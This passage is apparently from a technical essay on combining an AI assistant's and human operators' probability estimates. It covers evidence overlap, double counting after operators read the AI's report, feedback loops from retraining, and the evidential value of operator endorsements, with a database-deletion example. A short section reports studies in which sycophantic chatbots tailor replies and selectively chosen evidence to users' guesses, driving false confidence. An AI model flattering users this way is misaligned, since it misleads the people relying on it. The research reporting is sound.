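The first equation says that the AI's evidence should count once on average. All of it enters the pool through the AI's report with weight w_A, and a share λ of it enters again through the human's report with weight w_H. The second equation says the same for the human's evidence, since λτ_A/τ_H is the share of the human's cues that the AI also holds. The solution is

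- w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)
- w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

If the AI and the operator are equally capable, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). The rule then adds their log-odds when there is no overlap (λ = 0) and averages them when the overlap is complete (λ = 1).

| Overlap λ | Weight on each report | Both at 80% | AI 90%, operator 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 86% | 94.2% |
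| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 89.0% |

(In the bottom row the two hold identical evidence, so under the model they could not actually report 90% and 88%. The 89.0% is what the formula approaches as λ nears 1.)

The assistant should delete the database only if the pooled credence exceeds 95.2%, which, with an even prior, requires λ to be below about 0.40. If both parties know that 80% of old databases are unused, the weights apply only to the evidence beyond that base rate. The pooled credence is then 94.3% with no overlap and 91.1% with an overlap of one half, so the assistant should leave the database alone whatever λ is. In experiments with online workers, Kong and colleagues estimated overlaps of only about 0.07 and 0.13 for two chatbots, but those workers were answering exam questions, and an operator who has worked beside an AI for a year may overlap with it much more.

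At λ = 0.5, the best weights are 2/3 and overcount the shared evidence, as in Satopää's example of two experts who share one of three quantities. Two equally capable sources with this overlap are worth 1.33 independent ones when the decision maker sees only their credences. If the decision maker could see their cues, the sources would be worth 1.5.

When the AI and the operator differ in capability, the weights depend on which cues each of them knows. Suppose there are 32 cues about the database, and the operator knows 8 of them. The table shows how the weights change as AIs find more cues, assuming each AI's cues are a random sample of the 32.

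| AI's cues | Expected shared cues | λ | Operator's weight | AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The weights are for an AI that shares exactly the expected number of cues. The expected overlap stays at a quarter throughout, because an AI that samples at random picks up familiar and unfamiliar cues in a constant proportion, but the share of the operator's cues that the AI also holds rises from a quarter to all of them. An AI that knew everything its operator knew could ignore the operator's credence. Conversely, if λ is 1 and the operator has further evidence, the AI's weight is 0 and the operator's is 1, so the answer is the operator's 88%, as in the earlier case where the operator accepted the whole report and then remembered a concern.

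Negative weights never arise in this model. Shared cues cannot outnumber the human's cues, so λτ_A is at most τ_H and the human's weight is at least zero. A negative weight in the backup example must therefore have some cause besides shared evidence, such as an operator who misreads the evidence in the same direction as the AI. Real operators do misread evidence, so a developer who fits weights to past data may well get a negative one.

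### Fitting the dependence to past forecasts

With enough past cases, a developer can fit the joint distribution of the reports directly. Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, did this for classifiers, programs that give a probability for each of several categories. They found that pooling should reduce uncertainty less the more correlated the classifiers are, and not at all when the correlation is 1. The pooled probabilities can still be better than each classifier's own, because the model also learns how each one tends to err. For example, if a classifier has been right 97% of the time when it gave a probability of 90%, the model corrects for that whether or not a second classifier agrees.

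A 2026 model applies this approach to people's probability estimates and attributes their correlation to the questions. Each estimate depends on the person's skill and the question's difficulty. Everyone does well on an easy question and gives about 50% when nobody knows the answer. On a trick question, most people are confidently wrong together, so treating their estimates as independent causes the most error there. The model estimates people's skills from questions with known answers. For a new question, it estimates whether a set of confident answers is more likely to come from an easy question or a trick one.

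The developers tested the model on 85 students, who each judged the same 180 statements true or false and gave a probability. One statement, that the official language of the United States is English, was false at the time, but most students were sure it was true. Among statements with the same true answer, two students' estimates had a correlation of about 0.3 on average. If log-odds were correlated to the same degree, Clemen and Winkler's formula would make the 85 students worth only a little more than three independent ones.

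| Pooling method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best Bayesian model that assumes independence | 0.141 |
| Recalibrating each student, then averaging log-odds | 0.125 |
| Model with skill and difficulty | 0.118 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, so lower is better. The models that assumed independence gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1, which made them score worse than recalibrated averaging. Modelling the correlation removed most of that overconfidence, but the gain over averaging was only 0.007.

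The model accounts only for correlation that comes from everyone facing the same questions, so it could not represent a group in which three operators had read the AI's report and two had not. It also requires each member's skill to stay the same, but developers may replace an AI several times a year.

### A likelihood that nobody knows

A decision maker who has no such records must estimate the likelihoods by judgment. Critics object that supra-Bayesian pooling only moves the difficulty to that estimate. Someone who could not say how to combine 90% and 88% is unlikely to know how often an operator says 88% when the AI has said 90% and the database is in use. The exact answer is correct only if the likelihoods are correct, and wrong likelihoods can do harm, as they did when the developer assumed a correlation of 0.9.

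Morris derived a multiplicative rule from axioms to avoid assessing a complicated likelihood. Clemen replied in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) that the rule gives the decision maker no way to express how the expert's assessment depends on their own. The decision maker must still calibrate the expert, and doing this properly requires the assessment Morris wanted to avoid. The assistant would therefore have to know how often the event occurs when the operator says 88% and the assistant itself has said 90%, not just the operator's general record.

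The same reply applies to other simple rules. An AI that adds its log-odds to those of an equally capable operator in effect sets λ to 0, and one that averages them sets it to 1. An AI that ignores its operator in effect assumes it already has all of the operator's evidence. Developers who choose one of these rules to avoid guessing the overlap have still picked a value for it, usually an extreme one.

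Simple pooling rules make assumptions too, but that doesn't show that an explicit guess at the overlap will do better. That depends on how far off the guess is and how much the result changes with it. For two equally capable sources at 80% with a true overlap of 0.5, the correct pooled credence is 86%. A guess of 0.3 gives 89% and a guess of 0.7 gives 84%, while adding gives 94% and averaging gives 80%, so even a rough guess improves on both rules in this case. But when one source is much more accurate than the other and the correlation is high, as in the last row of the backup table, a poor guess can be worse than using the better source alone.

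Kahn's simulations give some idea of how much assuming independence can worsen pooled forecasts. He generated forecasts from ten experts with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and pooled them in several ways. The rule that assumes independence scored steeply worse as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Averaging probabilities did badly when the experts were independent, but was about as good as the correct model at a correlation of 0.5. A developer who suspects a lot of overlap but can't estimate it would therefore lose little by averaging, at least with sources as alike as Kahn's simulated experts.

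However, linear pooling doesn't correspond to any particular overlap, and no likelihood would make it exactly right. If people start from a common prior, update on true information and hold different evidence, no fixed positive weights make the average of their probabilities agree with Bayes' rule in every case. Linear pooling can still come close to the right answer, as it did in Kahn's simulations.

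### When geometric pooling gives the Bayesian answer

Geometric pooling can be exactly right without anyone specifying how the sources depend on each other. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that it agrees with the supra-Bayesian answer under these conditions:

- Everyone starts from the same prior, which gives every possible state of the world some probability above zero.
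- Each person learns something true that rules out some of the states, and updates by Bayes' rule.
- Everyone knows which pieces of information each person might have received.
- Each person reports a probability for every state, not just for the claim at issue.

Suppose the database is equally likely to be unused, used only by the finance department, used only by legal, or used only by sales. The assistant has ruled out sales, and the operator has ruled out finance and legal.

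| | Unused | Finance | Legal | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Operator | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Linear pool | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Geometric pool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between them, the two have ruled out every department, so the database must be unused. The geometric pool gives this answer because it multiplies probabilities, so any state to which either party assigns zero stays at zero. Statisticians often count this as a defect of geometric pooling, since one person's mistaken zero vetoes a possibility for everyone. When all the information is true, though, the veto carries each person's evidence into the pool. The linear pool still gives a 25% chance that the sales department uses the database, although the assistant knows it does not.

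Overlap causes no double counting under these conditions. If both parties had ruled out sales, the pool would exclude it, just as it does when only one has. The weights don't affect the result either, provided they are nonzero and sum to 1. On the states that nobody has excluded, everyone's probabilities have the same proportions as the prior, and a weighted geometric average preserves them. Baccelli and Stewart point out that the result is correct even if the best-informed person has the smallest weight.

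This result is compatible with the earlier finding that geometric pooling gives private evidence only half its weight, because the two cases differ in what people report. Ruling out a state moves its log-odds to minus infinity, and halving that changes nothing. Evidence that makes a state less likely without ruling it out, such as a suggestive log file, fits the conditions only if the states also specify the file's contents. Someone who has read the file must then give zero probability to every state in which its contents are different, so reporting their full distribution discloses what is in the file.

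An operator who reports one number discloses much less. In the table, the assistant's probability that the database is unused is 33% and the operator's is 50%. Averaging the log-odds gives 41%, although the two together have enough evidence to be certain. Baccelli and Stewart show that when the decision maker only needs to compare the probabilities of two events, people can leave out any state that belongs to neither. This doesn't shorten the report for a decision about deletion, because every state belongs to either "unused" or "in use". An operator who thinks a database is unused but cannot say why has no zeros to report, so the assistant must again estimate how much of that impression comes from evidence it already has.

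## Credences reported after reading the AI's output

Some of an operator's impression may come from the assistant's own report. The assistant can subtract that part if it knows how much weight the operator gave the report.

Start from even prior odds. Let h be the log-odds that the operator would have reported on their own evidence, and a the AI's log-odds. After reading the report, the operator adds a fraction β of the AI's log-odds to their own and reports

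r = h + βa

So β is the weight already given to the AI. It is 0 if the operator ignored the report and 1 if they added all of it. If h and a come from conditionally independent evidence, the correct pooled log-odds are h + a. The assistant never sees h, but it can substitute r − βa, which gives

correct pooled log-odds = r + (1 − β)a

An assistant that adds its full log-odds to the operator's gets h + (1 + β)a instead, counting a fraction β of its own evidence twice.

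Suppose the assistant has to decide about another old database. The operator would have given a 70% probability that it is unused, the assistant gives 90%, and β is one half.

| | Log-odds | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone (h) | 0.85 | 2.33 | 70% |
| Assistant (a) | 2.20 | 9 | 90% |
| Operator after reading the report (h + ½a) | 1.95 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Assistant's log-odds added again (h + 1½a) | 4.14 | 63 | 98.4% |
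| Correct pool (h + a) | 3.04 | 21 | 95.5% |
| Average of the two reports (½h + ¾a) | 2.07 | 7.9 | 88.8% |

Adding the log odds makes the pooled odds three times too high. This factor is the AI's odds raised to the power β, here the square root of 9, so it doesn't depend on what the operator knew. If the AI had been at 99%, the pooled odds would be about ten times too high. The error is therefore largest when the AI is most confident, which is also when it is most likely to act.

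Averaging gives too low a figure and still double counts the AI's evidence, giving it one and a half times the weight of the operator's, just as adding does. When the AI and the operator disagree, this can move the answer across 50%. Suppose the operator's credence before reading the AI's report is 30% and the AI's is 65%, so the correct pooled credence is 44%. If the operator moves to 37% after reading the report, adding gives 52% and averaging gives 51%.

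With a prior other than 50%, the correction applies only to the AI's evidence beyond that prior. Suppose the AI and the operator both know that 80% of old databases are unused, and the operator has added half of the AI's evidence beyond this base rate to their own. If the AI then reports 90% and the operator 87.5%, the pooled probability is 91.3%.

### The cost of acting on the double-counted figure

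Suppose deleting this database gains 1 unit if it is unused and loses 30 if it is in use. Deletion has positive expected value only if the probability that the database is unused exceeds 30/31, or about 96.8%. The double-counted probability of 98.4% exceeds this, so the assistant deletes the database and expects to gain about half a unit. At the correct probability of 95.5%, the expected value is 21/22 − 30/22, a loss of about 0.41 units.

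Since the gain is 1, deletion has positive expected value whenever the odds exceed the size of the loss. An assistant that double counts will wrongly delete the database for any loss between 21 and 63 units. At a loss of 60 units, the expected value of deleting is about −1.8. An assistant that averages will wrongly keep the database for any loss between 7.9 and 21 units. At a loss of 10 units, it forgoes an expected gain of 0.5.

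The assistant sees only the 90% and the 87.5%, and those two reports are compatible with any value of β.

| β | Operator's credence before reading | Correct pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 0.25 | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 95.5% |
| 0.75 | 57.4% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 87.5% |

With a possible loss of 30, the assistant should delete the database only if β is below about 0.34. Adding in full is correct in the top row, where the operator ignored the report.

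A developer could try to learn the weights from past cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* describes an approach by Wright and colleagues, who fit a second model to cases with recorded predictions from both the person and the AI. If the operators had read the report first and β stayed constant, a model that is linear in log-odds should give the operator a weight of 1 and the AI a weight of 1 − β. But if the operators worked alone while the developer collected the data, both weights would be 1, and the pool would start double counting once the company began showing operators the report.

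### Full use and pure deference

When β is 1, as in the bottom row of the table, the operator has already done the pooling, so the AI's figure should get no further weight and the final answer is the operator's 87.5%. If the operator overreacts, β is greater than 1, and the correction subtracts some of the AI's log-odds from the operator's report.

Pure deference means that the operator sets their own evidence aside and repeats the AI's figure. The report is then r = a, and the pooled credence should stay at 90%. A report of 90% could also come from an operator who made full use of the AI's figure and whose own evidence happened to be neutral. The pooled credence is the same, but the deferring operator may still know something that would have changed it. (An operator who examines the AI's reasoning and then agrees may also be giving evidence, if they would have objected to a bad argument.)

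Many people don't add log-odds at all, but move part of the way from their own figure to the AI's. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who saw a single AI forecast gave it an estimated weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on the system. Those are weights in an average of two forecasts, so they are not values of β. An operator who averages log-odds with weight w on the AI reports

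r = (1 − w)h + wa

With w at one half, the operator in the example reports 82.1%. If the assistant adds its own log-odds to those of the report, it gets 97.6%, which still triggers the deletion. This result counts half of the operator's evidence and one and a half times the assistant's. Doubling the log-odds of the operator's report gives the correct pool, which is again 95.5%. A developer who mistakenly assumed that this operator adds the assistant's log-odds to their own, with β at one half, would get 93.2%.

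The correction becomes less reliable as w approaches 1. To recover h, the assistant has to divide by 1 − w, so at a weight of 0.9 it multiplies any error in the operator's reported figure by ten. At a weight of 1, the report contains none of the operator's own evidence, so h cannot be recovered from it.

### Exposure combined with overlap

So far h and a have been independent, but the operator may have held some of the AI's evidence before reading the report. The assistant should then undo the exposure first, by working out h = r − βa, and only afterwards apply the weights for the overlap λ. For an equally capable AI and operator, the two steps combine into

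pooled log-odds = (r + (1 − β)a) / (1 + λ)

In the running example, an overlap of one half lowers the pooled credence from 95.5% to 88.4%. Skipping the first step and applying the same weights to the two reported credences gives 94.1%, because the weights correct for evidence the operator already had but not for what the operator took from the AI's output.

The formula also qualifies the advice about full use. An operator who adds all of the AI's log-odds to their own, without noticing that they already knew half of the evidence, has double counted before the assistant does anything. The operator in the example would report 95.5%, but the pooled credence should be 88.4%.

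A β of one half can also mean that the operator was careful. Suppose they recognised half of the AI's evidence as things they already knew, and added only the other half. If that half accounts for half of the AI's log-odds, they report 87.5%, the same figure as before, but it now reflects everything both parties know and needs no correction. An assistant that interpreted the β as underuse and applied the formula for independent evidence would raise the figure to 95.5%. To decide whether to apply the formula, the assistant would have to know why the operator gave its evidence only half weight.

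### Several operators who read the same report

If n operators each add a fraction β of the AI's log-odds, a, to their own, the sum of their reported log-odds counts the AI's evidence nβ times. The correct pool is then that sum plus (1 − nβ)a, provided the operators' own evidence is independent. With two operators and a β of one half, the AI should add the operators' log-odds together and leave out its own. For example, if the AI's probability is 90% and both operators would have reported 70% alone, both now report 87.5%, and the correct pool is 98%. With three operators and the same β, the AI should subtract half of its own log-odds from the sum.

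Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, study the same problem under the name "data incest". In their example, a diner rates a restaurant as excellent. A second diner sees the rating, visits and agrees. The first diner then takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another good one. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles show how to remove the double counting with a weighted sum of log beliefs, whose weights depend only on who saw whose opinion. For two operators who both make full use of the AI's report, the weights are 1 for each operator and −1 for the report.

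They also prove that this is possible only if whoever does the pooling has direct access to every opinion that needs a nonzero weight. A manager who asks two operators for their credences but never sees the report they both read cannot subtract its influence, even if the manager knows they read it.

### Repeated rounds

An assistant that asks about the database on Monday and again on Friday, adding log-odds each time, grows more confident without new evidence. To see how fast, suppose two sources both start at 60%. They pool by adding or averaging their log-odds, each adopts the result as its own credence, and they pool again.

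| Round | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 3 | 96% | 60% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 60% |

If the AI's and the operator's credences are pooled by adding their log-odds, the pooled log-odds double every round. If the AI and the operator began with independent evidence, 69% is the correct credence, and about three in ten claims held at that credence are false. By the fourth round, the pooled credence would be high enough to justify deleting a database worth 30 units.

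Double counting is an easy mistake to make because the same calculation is correct the first time. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) models people who update correctly when they first hear from their neighbours, then repeat the same calculation out of habit. They multiply their beliefs together at each exchange, and the group ends up putting all its probability on the best-supported possibilities. Someone who saw all the original evidence would have left some probability on the others.

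Economists call the underlying error persuasion bias, which DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) define in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* as a failure to account for repetition in the information people receive. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate. An assistant whose report goes to fifty operators is very well connected. An operator who hears its conclusion from five colleagues, each of whom seems to have reached it independently, may count it five times.

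In *Influential listeners*, a laboratory study, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that influence after repeated communication depended on listening to many people as well as on being heard by many. An AI that collects its operators' credences and then circulates a summary does both.

People exchange opinions in patterns that allow double counting. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles analysed 1,658 trials in which pairs of students judged which of two groups of circles had the larger average diameter, seeing each other's last answer before answering again. In 79% of trials, one student's answer could have influenced the partner's and then been taken as independent confirmation. In 21% of trials, this was possible and at least one student also changed their answer. The study didn't record the students' private impressions, so the data can't establish that double counting caused the changes.

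An echo can also start with the operator, because if they mention their own view when asking a question and the AI leans towards it, the AI's answer already contains part of h. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, which was that all three were even. Participants told a chatbot their guess, received another set, and guessed again. Of those who saw random sets that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, and their average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw sets from the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% found it, and their average confidence rose by 5 points. Batista and Griffiths explain that an example chosen to fit a guess looks like a test that the guess has passed.

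Careful reasoning does not fully protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations in which a perfectly Bayesian user took the chatbot to be impartial. When the chatbot tried to please the user in every reply, half of the users at some point became at least 99% confident of something false. Even when it did so in only one reply out of ten, this happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning users that it might be sycophantic each reduced the problem but did not remove it. A chatbot restricted to true facts could still choose which ones to mention. Subtracting a known share of the AI's log-odds would not fix this, because the operator's view has affected which evidence the AI shows them.

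### Retraining on text written after consulting the model

A developer may create a feedback loop by retraining a model on text that its users wrote after consulting it. Suppose each new version of the assistant starts from its original evidence and adds the operator's latest log-odds as though they were independent. The operator always starts from their own evidence and adds half of the current version's log-odds. In the running example, the assistant goes from 90% to 98.4%, then 99.4%, and levels off at 99.8%, although the correct figure is 95.5% throughout. The final log-odds are the correct ones divided by 1 − β, which is twice the correct value here.

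With more operators, the AI's confidence may not level off. If two operators each use half of the AI's log-odds, its confidence grows by a fixed amount with every version, and with three it grows exponentially. Developers do not add log-odds when they retrain a language model, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how large the effect would be.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which people also keep gathering new evidence. Many users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone makes new measurements and also adopts the other side's conclusions, discounted by some degree of trust. The result depends on the product of the number of users, their trust in the AI and the AI's trust in them. If this product is at most 1, the estimates converge on the truth. If it exceeds 1, they will certainly not, because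 the weight of old conclusions multiplies each round while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so errors in the first few measurements are never outweighed. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to prevent convergence on the truth. For people alone, *Bayesian Learning without Recall* (2016) similarly proved that groups who keep adding log-odds cannot learn the truth if the network feeds opinions back strongly enough.

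Evidence that this happens outside models is thin. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 language-model agents who repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the agents' own opinions, and the group moved to an extreme position on all four topics. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good, so the simulation could show convergence but not error. They also examined WildChat, a set of 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward when each of three new model versions came into use. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, this variety rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and people may have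 begun using the new versions for other tasks.

Averaging keeps a population's confidence from growing without limit, but it can still give some people's evidence too much weight. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each begin with one equally good piece of evidence and then repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions with an AI's output, while the AI retrains on the population's current opinions. Everyone eventually agrees, and the best possible consensus is the plain average of what they started with. In a population split into a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves, the majority's evidence already gets too much weight, and a model that retrains on the resulting opinions can give it even more. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the final consensus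 is worse than it would be without the AI.

The speed of retraining matters because a developer rarely knows how divided the users are or how much they rely on the model. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some choices of training weights improve the consensus across the whole range of conditions they consider if retraining is slow enough, but essentially none do if it is fast enough. They also find that separate models, each trained only on the opinions of the group with first-hand evidence about a topic, improve the consensus on every topic compared with having no model, and that replacing them with one global model worsens the consensus on at least one topic.

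## What an operator's agreement adds

An operator's agreement can add evidence even when they would have had no opinion without the AI's report. For example, an operator may read the AI's case for deleting a database, check each step, find nothing wrong and agree. Whether that agreement is new evidence depends on what the operator would have done if the AI had been wrong. Subtracting the AI's share from the operator's credence would remove any such evidence, because it treats everything the operator took from the report as repetition.

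### The guru and the followers

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree should care how many other people side with each. One example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman argues that someone who already knows the guru's view should give the followers' views no weight, even though the followers share all the guru's opinions and are therefore exactly as reliable.

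The argument starts from Bayes' rule. On learning that the guru believes a claim, the layperson should multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio of that belief. On learning that a follower believes it too, the layperson should multiply the odds again, by

P(follower believes it | guru believes it, claim true) ÷ P(follower believes it | guru believes it, claim false)

A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. Goldman extends this to people who follow the guru only some of the time, such as 80% or 40%. Their agreement still adds nothing if they are equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower's agreement supports the claim only if they are more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false.

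An opinion can be reliable and still not be worth counting. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes someone who asks three friends and adopts the majority answer. If an operator did this with three AIs that were each right 80% of the time on separate evidence, the operator would be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the AIs. But the operator's answer would add nothing for a manager who had already seen the three AIs' answers.

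Adam Elga thinks people should move toward the opinions of equally competent people who disagree with them, and Thomas Kelly argues against the general version of that view, but both accept that dependent opinions should count for less. As Barnett reports, Elga calls the need to discount such opinions "completely uncontroversial", and Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". In a passage that Alves and Posselt translate in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Kelly adds that a few people who reach a belief separately can be better evidence for it than millions who do not.

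Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be more than a reflector. The second expert can reach a conclusion without relying on the first, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or the second expert can listen to the first's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. An operator who checks the AI's report is in this second position.

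### The weight of an endorsement

Suppose the company reviews the assistant's past claims and finds that the operator endorsed 95% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. If the assistant assigns a claim a probability of 90%, the operator's endorsement raises the odds from 9:1 to 14.25:1, or 93%. A second, independent source at 90% would have raised them to 81:1, or 98.8%.

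A rejection from the same operator has much more effect than an agreement. The operator rejects 5% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so a rejection divides the odds by eight and lowers the assistant's probability from 90% to 53%. The table varies the share of false claims the operator accepts, keeping the share of true claims they accept at 95%.

| False claims endorsed | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Credence after endorsement | Credence after rejection |
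|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 91% | 69% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 93% | 53% |
| 30% | 3.17 | 97% | 39% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 98.8% | 33% |

The operator in the top row is Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, and even their rejections give no evidence about whether a claim is true. If a wrong deletion does 20 units of harm, the assistant should delete only when it is at least 95.2% confident, so the endorsement justifies deletion only if the operator lets through fewer than about 43% of false claims.

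An operator in the 60% row can still be worth consulting, mainly because they reject some mistaken plans. If the assistant is 97% confident that deleting the database is correct, it will do so without asking, for an expected gain of 0.37 units. If it asks the operator and deletes only when they endorse the plan, the expected gain rises to 0.56, because the operator stops 40% of the mistaken deletions and only 5% of the correct ones.

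These rates depend on how the AI argues and how carefully the operator reads. Barnett says that when someone is persuaded by a friend's argument, the weight of their agreement depends on how likely they were to accept a good argument and how likely they were to accept a bad one. A charismatic friend makes both likely, which brings the ratio of the two probabilities close to 1. If an AI argued more persuasively for its false claims than for its true ones, the ratio would fall below 1, and an operator's endorsement would be a reason to doubt the claim.

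### Followers who choose whom to follow

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey goes further than Goldman and rejects the principle that completely dependent beliefs add nothing. According to Barnett, she distinguishes two kinds of dependence. An autonomous follower assesses how reliable the source is, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already believe, so their agreement carries weight. A follower who does none of this is merely parroting. Lackey agrees that such followers add nothing, but she says this is because they are irrational, so no special principle about dependence is needed.

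Lackey and Goldman agree about an operator who checks the claim itself, but they seem to disagree about one who checks only the source. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) objects that Goldman's principle "is not in general true" and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about weather but be good judges of meteorologists, in which case their agreement is a sign that the meteorologist is worth listening to.

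Coady is right that such a follower can add something, but a calculation suggests that this doesn't refute Goldman's condition. Suppose a manager thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. The manager therefore gives each of its claims a 75% probability of being true. An operator decides whether to rely on the assistant by checking its record, never its individual claims. Such operators rely on 80% of good assistants and 40% of poor ones. If the operator adopts a claim, the manager should consider the assistant twice as likely to be good as poor, and raise the claim's probability to 80%.

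From the manager's point of view, though, this operator is not a non-discriminating reflector. True claims come more often from good assistants, so the operator follows 64% of the true claims and only 48% of the false ones. The ratio of these rates, 1.33, accounts for the whole increase. A manager who already knew the assistant's record would learn nothing from the operator's agreement, because the two rates would then be equal.

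Barnett's response to this kind of case also shows how often to count the follower. In the original example, one student copies another's exam answer after judging the other to be good at logic. That favourable judgment supports the answer, and would support it just as well if the copier fell ill and missed the exam. An operator who has decided to trust an AI has likewise given one piece of evidence about the AI's general reliability. A company that counted this decision again each time the operator approved a claim would be double counting.

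### Agreement without contact

Lackey's explanation also fails to cover people who reason well and never copy anyone. Barnett imagines two methods of telling the sex of a chicken, one based on its head movements and the other on its strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. One person uses the first method and judges a chicken to be female, while millions of others use the second and judge it to be male. An onlooker should give each answer 50%, because the millions are only repeating the result of one method applied to one chicken. Fifty operators who work through the same checklist would likewise count as one, even if none of them had spoken to the others or seen the AI's report.

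Barnett concludes that it matters whether an observer could have predicted one opinion from the other, not whether one caused the other. But competent people's opinions are always somewhat predictable from each other, and Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that independence has to be judged while holding fixed both the truth and common causes, such as the sunshine that made jurors lenient.

The rule that a database with no connections in ninety days is abandoned can serve as the common cause. Say that one database in ten is seasonal, holding something like tax records, whether or not anyone still uses it. The assistant and the operator each apply the rule on their own, with these results:

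- They each call 95% of unused databases unused.
- They never make that mistake about an ordinary database in use, which has recent connections.
- They each wrongly call 60% of the seasonal databases in use unused.

Once it is settled what kind of database it is and whether anyone uses it, neither party's answer says anything about the other's.

Overall, the assistant and the operator each wrongly call about 6% of in-use databases unused, so either one's judgment that a database is unused has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.06, or 15.8. From even odds, the assistant's judgment alone raises the probability that the database is unused to 94%. Treating the operator's agreement as independent would raise it to 99.6%. But if the assistant is wrong, the database must be seasonal, and then the operator is 60% likely to make the same mistake. The operator's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio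 of only 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, the same as the endorsement from the operator who had read the report, and the correct probability is 96%.

Holding the common cause fixed can also lower the credence. If someone points out that this database holds tax records, each party's judgment has a likelihood ratio of only 1.58, and the two together give a credence of 71%. Both parties may already have known about the tax records without realising that these made the ninety-day rule unreliable.

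Goldman rejects the presumption that opinions are independent until something suggests otherwise, because people who work in the same field so often take their views from some third expert. He attributes a proposal of this sort to the philosopher John Pollock.

### When reading the report first helps

A checker who depends on someone else's work can be more accurate than a person who starts from nothing. In one of Barnett's versions of the exam, a student answers five questions in six correctly, and a second student copies the answers but corrects half of the mistakes. If the second student never changes a correct answer, they get eleven questions in twelve right. Someone who could see only one of the two papers should choose the copier's.

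Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, work out a case in which seeing the first person's conclusion can help or mislead the second. Two experts investigate a plane crash that is equally likely to be sabotage or an accident, and each is wrong 20% of the time when working alone. If the second expert reads the first one's report before answering, the second's error rate falls to 10% when that report is right and rises to 40% when it is wrong. The table gives the resulting probability of sabotage.

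| Reports | Second expert worked alone | Second expert read the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Second says sabotage, first not yet heard | 80% | 84% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Second says sabotage, first says accident | 50% | 60% |

A second expert's agreement is less informative if they have read the first expert's report, and their disagreement is more informative. An expert who disagrees after reading the report therefore deserves more weight than one who disagrees without having seen it.

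The better arrangement depends on the decision. Someone who has both reports and only needs to name the more likely cause will be right 84% of the time if the second expert read the first report, and 80% if not. But if the decision requires a probability of at least 92%, only agreement between experts who worked separately will reach it. A company that needs high confidence before deleting anything may therefore do better with an operator who works independently of the AI.

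The advantage also depends heavily on the assumed error rates, and Pilditch and colleagues say how to set them is an open question. When they asked 200 people how often the second expert would be wrong after reading the report, the median answers were 15% if the report was right and 36% if it was wrong. With those figures, the 84% in the table falls to 81% and the 60% to 52%, so most of the benefit disappears.

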